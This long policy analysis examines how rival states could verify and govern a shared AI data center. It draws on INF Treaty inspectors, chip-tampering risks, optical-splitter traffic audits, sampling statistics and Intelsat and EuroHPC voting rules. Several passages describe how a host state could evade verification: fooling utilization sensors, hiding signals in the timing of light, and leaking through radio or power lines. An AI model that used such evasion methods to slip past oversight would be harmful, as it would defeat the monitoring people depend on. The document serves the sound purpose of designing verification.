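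The American debate is mostly about where chips are. Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could do the tracking that the proposed Chip Security Act would require, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the measures "potentially infeasible". Tracking would help members find chips missing from a joint site, but it would not give them any say over what the chips run.

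If the United States and China opened a facility in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on locks on the power supply, the network and the job scheduler. A determined host could get past most of these locks within days. The other members would need people at the site to notice the first attempt.

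## Inspectors, mixed crews and equipment that neither side trusts

A host that wanted to get past the locks on a joint facility would have to start with physical work. Cameras could record this, but the host supplies their electricity and could cut it, then blame a fault. The host would find it much harder to explain why foreign staff could no longer enter the building. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s, and each sent a team to live beside one of the other's missile plants.

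### The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Each had to destroy its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The treaty also banned producing new ones. This was hard to check at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, because the plant that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-25 had an extra stage and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

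The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams could watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. The Americans weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and used an imaging machine to see the length and diameter of what was inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and look inside with the cap off. The Soviet team could stop, weigh and measure large vehicles leaving Magna.

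The inspectors' right to stay depended on the Soviet Union continuing to assemble missiles that looked like banned ones. If it assembled none for 12 months, both teams would have to leave, though not in the first two years.

Much of the work was routine. The inspectors wrote their measurements on forms that both governments had agreed on, and each side kept an original of the monthly report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Soviet officials often raised the treatment of their own inspectors in Magna, Utah. American commanders returning to Washington often flew on to Utah to check on it, the same account says. Each government had people living under the other's control, which gave both a reason to treat their guests well. A joint AI facility at a single site would lack this balance, but spreading it across sites in several countries would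 restore it.

### What continuous presence adds

The INF Treaty also allowed short-notice inspections at other sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the yearly limits as 20 for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. Occasional visits suit missile bases because a missile may stay hidden for years, but a training run can be over in weeks. If inspectors could make two surprise visits a year to a data center, the chance of at least one falling within a 29-day run would be only about 15 percent. Resident staff would be there for the whole run, although they would still have to notice it.

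Remote sensors also work continuously, but a state can fool them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider distinguishing training from inference by how much of a chip's capacity is in use. Suppose training normally uses 40 percent and inference uses 20 percent. A state could make training look like inference by running it at half speed. The run would take twice as long, which a government set on cheating might accept.

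People and sensors work better together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors briefly read the code, confirm that the chips are running a permitted job and record how much power it draws. A meter could then monitor the power draw, and inspectors would need to see the code again only if the pattern changed. Similarly, at Votkinsk the imaging machine measured the missiles while inspectors made sure that no suspicious railcar bypassed it.

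Foreign staff would have to work inside a data center, because watching the gate would not be enough. Inspectors at a gate can spot a missile leaving on a railcar, but a trained model can leave through a cable or on a storage drive in someone's pocket, and a forbidden computing job can run without anything leaving the building.

### Operators, maintenance staff and guards

A joint facility could draw its whole workforce from several states, so that people from rival countries did the ordinary work together. Closer access to the machines would let these workers catch more cheating, but it would also let them steal more secrets.

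| Staff | What they could notice | What they could learn or take |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Unexpected deliveries, missing chips, unknown visitors | The building's layout and routines |
| Maintenance staff | New cables, swapped parts, opened cabinets | Details of the hardware, and drives or chips |
| Operators | Jobs that differ from the approved ones | Code, training methods and perhaps the model |

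Guards are the easiest to share. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data center would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive just by looking. The inspector would see the layout, the number of machines and how they were connected, which is what the inspection is meant to check. Inspectors could learn more at a missile plant, and the INF negotiators still found rules both sides could accept. This comparison works only if the data center holds no military equipment.

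Maintenance is riskier because staff have to open machines so often. If 5 percent of a million chips failed each year, staff would replace about 137 a day. Each replacement would be a chance to remove a working chip, install an altered one or attach a small transmitter. As a simple precaution, staff from rival states could work in pairs, with one doing the repair while the other watched and checked the serial numbers.

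Working in pairs, inspectors would need a fairly large staff. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. The 30 inspectors at Votkinsk could therefore keep about six people on duty at any time. A data center with 20 posts, each filled by a pair, would need about 200 people, and ten such sites would need 2,000. Employing them would cost little compared with a million chips, but they still could not inspect every chip often. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check all the hardware once, then recheck any that had undergone maintenance and a random sample of the rest.

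Operators are the hardest to share, because anyone who can check that a job is the approved one can usually also learn how it works. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who read code might have to live on site and have limited contact with home for a time. If AI were advancing quickly, the secrets they knew could be out of date within months or a couple of years. Harack and colleagues would reserve such isolation for serious disputes that could not be settled by machine. They add that inspectors could see the most sensitive material early in their posting, then do less sensitive work until they were free to travel.

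Personal ties would form in any case. George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, kept a deep respect for the Soviet rocket officers there, according to The Moscow Times (2012). The Soviet Defence Ministry had also hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at the site, and the posting led to marriages. Friendship can help a crew settle a quarrel over a broken seal before it reaches the two presidents. It can also make an engineer reluctant to report a colleague, or give an intelligence service someone to put pressure on. Rotating staff regularly would reduce these risks, but it would also make it harder for crews to settle disputes themselves.

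Whether the extra detection is worth the extra spying depends on how much a cheater could lose compared with what it could gain. Deterrence works if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If a state would lose five times what it hoped to gain, a detection chance of just over 20 percent would be enough. Guards and paired maintenance crews might provide that without seeing any code. If a state expected cheating to give it a decisive lead in AI, the gain might exceed any likely punishment, and even near-certain detection would not deter it.

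### Chips that nobody can vouch for

A mixed crew watching a machine from the outside cannot see whether someone altered its chips in the factory. Scher and Thiergart encountered this problem when they considered a "mutually trusted data center", where states could re-run a sample of each other's jobs without leaking secrets. Its chips would depend on companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, any of which could have added a hidden weakness, on its own or under government orders. They think a solution might take years of joint work. Open-source processors offer a precedent, but they are far slower than AI chips.

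Inspection cannot reliably show that a chip has not been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Harack and colleagues note that methods for examining a chip's full structure may exist but would destroy the chip. States could examine a few chips this way, but that would not prove that the others had not been sabotaged.

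China would have the most reason to worry if the facility used Nvidia chips, and the United States would if it used Huawei chips. An altered chip could send secrets out, report false results or ignore the shared locks after a seizure.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would verify and guard, probably in a third country. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy everything inside that could store data. They see it mainly as a place for checking other data centers, but states could also move training and inference there. Auditors could then check that work on site, without carrying secrets between countries. Construction could begin at once, but nobody has publicly described a reliable way to secure such a building against the most capable governments.

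### Recording traffic without trusting the other side's chips

To avoid relying on mutually trusted chips, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes that each state use its own computers and connect them only through parts simple enough for both to inspect. The June 2026 draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

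The most important part is an optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no software or chip, and anyone with a microscope can check it.

Suppose China owns a data center and the United States wants to check how China uses it. All the traffic enters and leaves through a few fibres at the edge of the building, or of a sealed group of machines inside it. When a user sends a question to a chatbot there, a splitter passes a copy of the light to an American recording device. The device computes a digital fingerprint of each slice of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the United States. China stores the traffic and a list of what each slice contains.

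A second splitter gives China a copy of the outgoing signal so that it can check that the American device is not sending out anything else. Chinese computers work out the same fingerprints from their own records. The device might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, a Chinese relay turns the signal into electricity and back into light, and sends it on at irregular intervals. The Americans then need to check the relay, so another splitter gives them a copy of its output.

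In the later audit, the United States picks some fingerprints at random and sends the list through a one-way link to a sealed room in the data center. China must then supply the matching traffic, along with the model and settings it used. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each group reruns the job and checks whether the rules allowed it. A verdict leaves the room only if all the groups agree, and it normally lists only which fingerprints passed.

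Re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which a state may distrust even in its own group of computers. Cankaya would have a small, simple computer control them. This computer sends the AI chip the question but not the answer that China recorded. It then compares the two answers itself, so a tampered chip cannot fake a match.

An audit can fail in three ways. If China cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match the fingerprint, China fails outright. If the traffic matches but the computers get a different answer when they repeat the job, China may have lied about the job or there may be a technical fault. If the groups of computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. A deliberate disagreement can send a tiny message to the outside world, so the two states would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

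Cankaya designed the system for data centers that one state owns. In a jointly controlled facility, every member could attach its own recording devices, and equipment in the sealed room could check that the machines had run only the jobs that the key-holders authorised. Each member would need to trust only its own among the few racks in that room, which is much easier than finding a million chips that everyone trusts.

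An altered chip could leak secrets, return false results or bypass the shared locks. The design deals with the first two, because leaked secrets would have to pass the splitters and repeating the job would expose false results. It does not deal with the third. A chip with a hidden way around the locks might behave perfectly for years, until its maker's government seized the building. No audit of past traffic would reveal the weakness, because nobody would have used it yet.

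Signals can also escape through radio waves, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could hold these leaks below a few kilobits per second but probably not stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to leak out. But about 11 megabytes of text could escape each day, enough to give a hidden user a couple of million words of answers. Even a few bits leaking from the sealed room might matter, so that room would need much stricter protection than the rest of the building.

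### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a share *p* of the work in a data center breaks the rules. A single random check misses the violations with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident, the auditors need this probability to be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

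*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 random checks find no violations, the auditors can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.99 percent of the work broke the rules. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03 percent. These limits don't depend on the size of the data center.

The amount of computing that could stay hidden depends on the facility's size. A million H100s can do about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a month, so 1 percent of their work is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. With 10,000 clean checks, at most 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could be hidden, which is below the ceiling. Auditors would need about 3,000 clean checks a month to rule out a secret run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 30,000 if the facility had ten million chips.

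Checking eight canisters a year at Votkinsk looks weak by this measure, because eight clean checks rule out only violation rates above 31 percent. The inspectors could accept so few checks because they also measured and imaged the railcars, and because finding a single SS-20 in the wrong canister would have caused a scandal.

### When the sampling rule fails

The rule assumes that the state cannot predict which records the auditors will choose, and that each record represents the same amount of computing. If the auditors picked jobs at random from a list, a huge training run would be no more likely to be picked than a single chatbot question, and they would almost certainly miss the training run. They would have to choose random slices of chip time instead.

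A check can also examine a violation and fail to recognise it. If checks recognise only a tenth of the violations they examine, 300 clean checks rule out a violation rate above 10 percent, not 1 percent. It is easy to match a model against an approved list, but harder to judge whether a conversation about chemistry is helping someone build a weapon.

Some violations are too rare for sampling to catch reliably. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and some 5 million forbidden requests a day could go unnoticed even after 10,000 checks found no violation. Sampling can show that a data center is not doing forbidden work on a large scale, but not that nobody has asked a single dangerous question.

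False alarms are also a problem. If software faults made one in a thousand checks fail when no one was cheating, 10,000 checks a day would produce about ten false alarms daily, and a cheater could pass off a real violation as another fault. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like.

The sample also cannot include work that never passed through a splitter, and the calculation leaves out any chips that a state has hidden elsewhere. The rule covers only past work, so a monthly audit of a facility with ten million chips might begin weeks after a three-day training run had ended.

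### Why training is harder to check

Answering a chatbot question is a short job that a small group of chips can do alone. The question enters the building as text, and the answer leaves as text. To repeat the job exactly, auditors need the model, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they handled together. These details matter because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Only the number of requests handled together changes from moment to moment, and the operator can record it as a single number.

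If each question takes one chip ten seconds, 100 chips in the sealed room could repeat 10,000 questions in about 17 minutes.

Each step of a training run depends on the step before. If each step of a 29-day run on a million chips lasts ten seconds, the run has about 250,000 steps, and each uses ten million seconds of chip time. The same 100 chips would take 28 hours to repeat a single step and almost a year to repeat 300.

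The auditors would also need the weights from the start of each step they checked. For a one-terabyte model, saving the weights at every step would take 250,000 terabytes of storage. The facility could save them only every thousand steps, but the auditors might then have to repeat up to a thousand steps to reach the one they wanted. On 100 chips, that could take more than three years.

It would be better to check small parts of a step. If the million chips worked in a thousand groups, each with its own copy of the model, the auditors could repeat one group's share of a step in under two minutes, and 300 such shares in about eight hours. To do so, they would need a record of what the groups sent each other inside the building. Cankaya estimates in a research note on network taps that recording random samples of this traffic would add between 0.2 and 1.5 percent to the cost of a data center.

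Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules on training compute still rely on companies' self-reporting, because no technical tool for verifying training exists. They propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which would make the sealed room unnecessary. Such proofs are already possible for inference with smaller models. According to Cankaya, one chip took about 13 minutes to prove a single response from a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to bring the upper bound on the violation rate below 0.03 percent. For a model a hundred times larger, they might produce about a tenth as many.

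### What was ready in 2026

The simplest methods were the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology and have many precedents. A government could weaken them by giving secret work only to people it trusted not to talk. Some chip-based tools were also on sale. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, existing chips can prove that they are genuine, and some can show an outsider what code they are running in a protected area. Both functions require trust in the chip's maker, which rival states may not share.

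| Component | State in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Ready | Unclear how well they work against a determined state |
| Resident inspectors, guards and cameras | Ready | Political permission |
| Optical splitters and ordinary traffic recorders | On sale; stock exchanges use similar recorders | Tests on the fastest links inside AI data centers |
| Recorders secure against hostile governments | In development | A tested device |
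| Exact repetition of inference | Shown on a small model | Speed |
| Proof that a machine's memory is empty | First experiments | Speed and completeness |
| AI systems that judge whether a job broke the rules | Early demonstrations | Resistance to deliberate deception |
| Hard-wired filter that removes hidden signals from traffic | Not built | A first prototype |
| Sealed room with three sets of computers | Design only | A working model and a safe way to install it |
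| Mutually trusted data center | Design only | Security against the most capable governments |
| Repetition of frontier training | No tested method | Recording and storing the internal traffic |

Most of the missing devices would use parts manufacturers already make, and Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. That timeline looks optimistic for the sealed room, since nobody has yet tested the whole arrangement against skilled attackers. A mixed crew could start much sooner and help install and guard the recording equipment as it became available.

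The draft also leaves open what should happen after a failed check. The two states would have to agree in advance on how much more each must reveal, and on a procedure for deciding whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate violation. Cankaya regards this as partly a political question. A disputed canister at Votkinsk would have held a missile that both sides could measure, whereas a dispute over a training run might concern a rounding error that only a few engineers understood, some of them working for the state under suspicion.

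## Voting and veto rules for approving workloads

An audit finds a forbidden training run after it has happened, whereas the key-holders could stop one from starting by voting against it. But they can also mistakenly approve a dangerous workload or block a useful one. Requiring more votes for approval makes them less likely to approve dangerous workloads but more likely to block useful ones.

### The two errors

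Suppose five states have one vote each, and each state misjudges a workload 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If a workload needs three votes, a dangerous one gets through only when at least three states are wrong at once. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four states out of five. Under the same rule, a harmless workload fails only if at least three states wrongly refuse it, which is equally likely. If a workload needs four votes, two wrongful refusals block it, and under unanimity a single one does.

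| Votes needed | Dangerous workload approved | Harmless workload blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If the facility receives 1,000 requests a year and ten of them are dangerous, requiring three votes for approval lets a dangerous request through about once every 12 years and blocks eight or nine harmless ones a year. Requiring four votes lets a dangerous request through about once every 200 years but blocks 81 harmless ones a year. Requiring five votes blocks 405 harmless requests a year.

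In this example, requiring a fourth vote prevents one dangerous approval for about every 900 extra harmless jobs it blocks. Requiring a fifth prevents one for every 72,000. Few ordinary jobs could do enough damage to justify even a fourth vote, but a training run that might produce an AI nobody can control could justify requiring all five.

Nobody has measured how often governments would misjudge a workload, and they may not approve dangerous workloads as often as they refuse harmless ones. If each state were more cautious, approving only 2 percent of dangerous workloads but refusing 20 percent of harmless ones, a three-vote rule would let through 0.008 percent of the dangerous ones and block about 6 percent of the harmless ones. Both figures are lower than the table's figures for four votes, so members could choose a lower threshold if they trusted each other's reviewers to be careful. A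 state might also refuse a workload it knows to be harmless, to delay a rival or to get something in return. The more votes a workload needs, the more easily such refusals can block it.

### When states vote together

The calculation assumes that states make mistakes independently, but allies often vote together. The next table shows what happens if three of the five states always follow the same leader.

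| Votes needed | Dangerous approved, five separate judgements | Dangerous approved, bloc of three | Harmless blocked, five separate judgements | Harmless blocked, bloc of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 1.9% | 8% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 41% | 27% |

Under the three-vote rule, the bloc decides every outcome and the other two states' votes have no effect. Under unanimity, a dangerous workload is a hundred times more likely to be approved than if all five states judged separately, although the chance is still small. Harmless workloads are also more likely to be approved, because they need only three independent approvals instead of five.

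States that are not allies can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose all five read one test report on a partly trained model, and there is a 1 percent chance that the test missed a danger in a way that would mislead them all. No voting rule can then bring the risk of a dangerous approval below 1 percent. A second test by a separate team, with the same failure rate but unrelated errors, would reduce that part of the risk to 0.01 percent, which would help far more than adding a fifth vote. The teams would need different methods as well as different employers, since two teams that used the same AI model to review code would probably overlook the same faults.

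### Two equal states

If the United States and China are the only members and have equal votes, approving a workload can require either one vote or both. If it requires one, each state can run whatever it likes and there is no joint control. If it requires both, each has a veto. Weighted voting doesn't change this when their shares are equal, because neither has a majority alone.

With the same 10 percent error rate, a mutual veto lets through 1 percent of dangerous workloads and blocks 19 percent of harmless ones. A third state could break ties, so that any two of the three could approve a workload. That would reduce the share of harmless workloads blocked to 2.8 percent but raise the share of dangerous ones approved to 2.8 percent.

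The tie-breaker would also end both vetoes. Either China or the United States could be outvoted by the other and the third state, even on a run it saw as a threat. Both rivals would therefore put pressure on the third state, and few countries could resist for long, because most depend on American technology, Chinese trade or both. The two rivals could instead take turns holding the casting vote, but a state that held it for a month could approve and complete a large run in that time.

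Other states would be more useful as an extra check than as tie-breakers. The table compares these arrangements.

| Rule | Dangerous workload approved | Harmless workload blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of the rivals and one tie-breaker | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both rivals and at least one of three other states | 0.27% | 19% |
| Both rivals and at least two of three other states | 0.03% | 21% |

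Requiring two of three other states to agree as well makes a dangerous approval about 36 times less likely than under the mutual veto alone, and it blocks only slightly more of the harmless work. Similarly, a UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The Council's history shows that such a rule does nothing to prevent deadlock between the states with vetoes.

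The third states would have to decide independently. If two of the three always voted with the United States, their approval would add nothing to the American vote.

### Who controls a vote in Forethought's plan

Forethought avoids the problem of two equal states by giving one state a majority. In its proposed project, votes are proportional to ownership. The United States owns 52 percent, and the eight other founders together own 15 percent. Countries in good standing receive another 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries may vote.

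The United States can pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If all 100 points carry votes, the United States has 52 and needs another 14.7. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so the nine together have 67, just over the threshold. If one of the eight dissents, the rest need votes from outside the group. Countries outside the group could not block a decision that all the founders supported, even if they bought every share on sale. China could buy all 23 points and still be well short of the third it would need for a veto.

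The result changes if companies buy the shares. Their points carry no votes, and the plan does not specify whether those points still count toward the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. The table assumes they don't.

| Who holds the 23 points for sale | Points that carry votes | US share of the votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
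| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 59% | 7 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |

In the last row, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes, which could happen on the first day because the project would sell the shares in stages. The table also assumes that countries in good standing can use their 10 points to vote even if they have not joined. The draft treaty leaves this unclear, since it lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. Without those votes, the American share in the last row would be 78 percent.

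Whether this matters depends on which part of Forethought's proposal the members adopt. In the main text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so the United States would have to persuade five others. Any four founders could block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them could do so with just 7.5 percent of the votes.

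The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote for major decisions, without the founders' consent. In that version, with companies holding the shares on sale, the United States could make every major decision alone. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding when to release a model, judging whether a country is in good standing, enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty. A two-thirds vote would also set the safety policy that training runs must follow, so the United States could write the policy and then approve runs under it.

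The difference may be an oversight, since Forethought wants meaningful limits on American power over the most important decisions. The simplest fix would be to require the founders' consent again. The members could also require two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The United States would then still need 14.7 more percentage points. If companies held the shares on sale, the other countries would have only 25 points between them, so the United States would need well over half of their votes.

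### How Intelsat voted

Forethought took much of this design from Intelsat, the satellite organisation it named the plan after. The United States could have built the satellite network alone but, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), chose a joint organisation largely to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War.

Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Votes depended on expected use of the network, estimated from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60 percent. States that joined later could have no more than 17 percent between them, so the American share could not fall below half.

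The committee that ran Intelsat had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for most matters. But decisions on 14 subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 points from others. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support.

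If 60 days passed without a decision on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches needed to get the first network running, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay the network but not stop it. American negotiators had insisted on including those three countries in the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc.

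The UK Treaty Series text set the voting threshold as a margin above the largest member's votes, so the United States needed allied support however large its share became. This protected the allies better than Forethought's draft treaty would. Adding a similar margin to Forethought's treaty would prevent the United States from reaching the threshold alone when companies bought the shares.

In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the members agreed on most things or the allies gave way because they knew how a vote would end.

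The allies accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. The interim agreement committed all the members to negotiate a permanent agreement, under which the United States expected to have less influence. That agreement, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in 1973. It limited any one governor to 40 percent of the board's votes and shared any excess equally among the other governors.

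Important decisions now needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. The United States, with 40 percent of the votes, could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had a guaranteed veto.

Forethought's draft treaty copies Intelsat's two-stage approach. Its rules would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But America's allies in Intelsat expected to catch up with its satellite technology, which would strengthen their position in the second negotiation. The first country to control AGI might keep extending its lead, leaving the other members with little to bargain with, so they would need to secure their protections in the first agreement.

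Voting was also only one source of control over Intelsat. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites under the temporary agreement, and the handover to Intelsat's own staff lasted until 1979. Congress could also affect the organisation from outside. Before Intelsat's privatisation in 2001, its board feared that a bill in Congress would break the agreement, so it began preparing an emergency meeting of all 143 member countries and an arbitration tribunal. According to SpaceNews, the dispute could have led to the expulsion of the United States. The board also told its managers to look for a home outside the United States for the privatised company.

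The Soviet Union was not part of the Intelsat agreement and launched its own system in 1971. Intelsat is therefore evidence that allies can accept weighted voting with a dominant partner, but not that a rival would.

### How EuroHPC shares its supercomputers

EuroHPC is a public body through which the European Union and about 30 countries buy and run supercomputers together. It owns the largest machines and shares ownership of the medium-sized ones with the countries that host them. This makes it one of the closest existing examples of shared computing, although its members are not trying to restrain each other.

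Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the Union has half the votes on EuroHPC's board and may not split them. For general administration, the participating countries share the other half equally. These decisions need the Union's vote and at least half of the countries' votes, so the Union can veto them but cannot make them alone.

Major decisions about a particular machine, such as choosing its supplier or selling it, need 75 percent of all votes. Each country's share of the votes depends on how much it has paid toward the machine. If one host country has paid the countries' whole share, it and the Union each have 50 percent of the votes, so either can block a decision. If several countries have paid, the Union needs the support of countries that together contributed at least half of the countries' money.

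Members mostly divide the computers' time rather than vote on what they run. The Union gets a share of each machine's time in proportion to what it paid, up to 50 percent on the largest machines and 35 percent on the medium-sized ones. The host countries get the rest and agree among themselves how to split it. The board sets the general conditions for the Union's share, and scientific reviewers choose most of the publicly funded projects.

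Dividing computing time between rivals would defeat the purpose of a facility meant to restrain them, though it avoids arguments between partners who only want a fair share. If the United States and China each had sole use of a million chips for six months a year, each could complete several runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without the other's approval. A joint facility could still divide time for work that both sides considered safe and vote on everything else.

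EuroHPC's emergency rule is the opposite of what rivals would need. At the European Union's request, the director must give direct access to work that the Union considers essential in a crisis, or for its security and defence. The board sets the terms in advance and does not vote on each case. In a facility shared by the United States and China, a rule that let one side start military work without a vote would end joint control.

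In January 2026, the European Union amended the regulation to cover "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centers that groups of companies and public bodies will run. For each one, the Commission and the countries that fund it will form a public governance body. The operators will need its approval to sell access to foreign customers who might threaten European security, to change who controls the site, or to move critical equipment outside the Union. Otherwise they will run the site as they see fit. An approved customer will not need permission for each job.

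Disputes over the agreement that governs each gigafactory go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which the member states already accept. If rivals such as the United States and China shared a facility, they would have no court above them that both trusted to decide whether a training run should go ahead.

### Separate rules for separate workloads

A large data center might process billions of chatbot requests a day, so governments could not vote on each one. Members would have to approve a model for a certain use, with a limit on total compute, and let the individual jobs run under that approval. Large training runs would be few enough to vote on individually. Stopping a dangerous run would need a third procedure, because there would be no time to hold a meeting.

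The following rules might suit a facility with both rivals and three other states.

| Type of workload | Starting it | Continuing it | If the members reach no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs within an approved use and budget | No separate vote, unless two states ask for one | Until the budget runs out | The job runs |
| Large training runs | Both rivals and two of the other three | Any three states, each week | The run does not start, or stops |
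| Emergency stops | Any one state, for three days | Two states can extend the stop | The run resumes |

If states vote weekly, continuing a run may need a lower threshold than starting it. A 29-day run would need five rounds of voting, including the one to start it. If every round required approval from four of five states and mistakes were independent from round to round, the states would wrongly stop a harmless run at some point 35 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would raise that to 93 percent, while requiring four states to start the run and three to continue it would lower it to 11 percent. Real reviewers would probably repeat their earlier judgements, which would lower all these figures.

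But a model may develop unexpected dangerous abilities during training, so the United States and China would probably want to keep their vetoes at fixed points during the run, such as the halfway mark. Requiring both rivals to agree at only one such point would block fewer harmless runs than requiring them to agree every week.

The right to stop a run needs as much care as the right to start one. If any state can stop a run permanently, the run needs the continuing consent of all five, regardless of the voting rule, because a state that lost the vote could then use the emergency stop. The emergency stop in the table therefore ends after three days unless a second state supports it. Members would also have to limit how often one state could use it, or that state could stop the run again every time it resumed.

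False alarms would still be expensive. At the mid-2025 price in MIRI's notes, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion. If the chips lasted four years, a three-day stop would waste about $64 million in chip costs alone. That is worth paying to stop a dangerous model, but a state could also use a stop to harass a rival.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests limiting the damage by letting each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, rather than giving it a switch for the whole project. Forethought thinks the United States might find this easier to accept. A state with a tenth of the chips could protest by destroying them, but the others could continue, so it could not stop a run that only it recognised as dangerous.

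Members might also disagree about which rule applies to a job. Intelsat had a similar problem, because important matters needed a weighted vote while procedural ones needed only a simple majority of governors. The chairman decided which category a matter belonged to, and two-thirds of the governors present could overrule that decision. In an AI facility, a state could present a training run as a series of routine tests. Total compute would be a better guide than the label on the request. Members could also let any one state move a job into the stricter category but require a vote to move it back.

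### What happens when nobody agrees

Every voting rule needs a default for when the members cannot decide. In a jointly controlled facility, the natural default is that a large run does not start. The chips can enforce this by themselves, since they stop when their licences expire. But this default favours whoever wants less AI development, and any state that is behind and needs time to catch up.

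It also favors the state with more computing power at home. In the earlier example, the United States keeps 7.5 units outside the facility and China keeps 1.5. Both lose when the shared machines are idle, but the United States loses less and can wait longer for a concession.

The members must also decide how to count a state that does not vote. EuroHPC counts absent members in the total, so an absence has the same effect as a refusal. Intelsat's early committee counted only the votes cast, but the United States could still prevent a decision by staying away, because the committee could not hold a valid meeting without it. For an AI facility, it would make sense to count silence as refusal for a large training run and as consent for routine work. Otherwise a government dealing with an election or a cyberattack might shut down ordinary services by accident, or find that the others had approved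 a large run in its absence.

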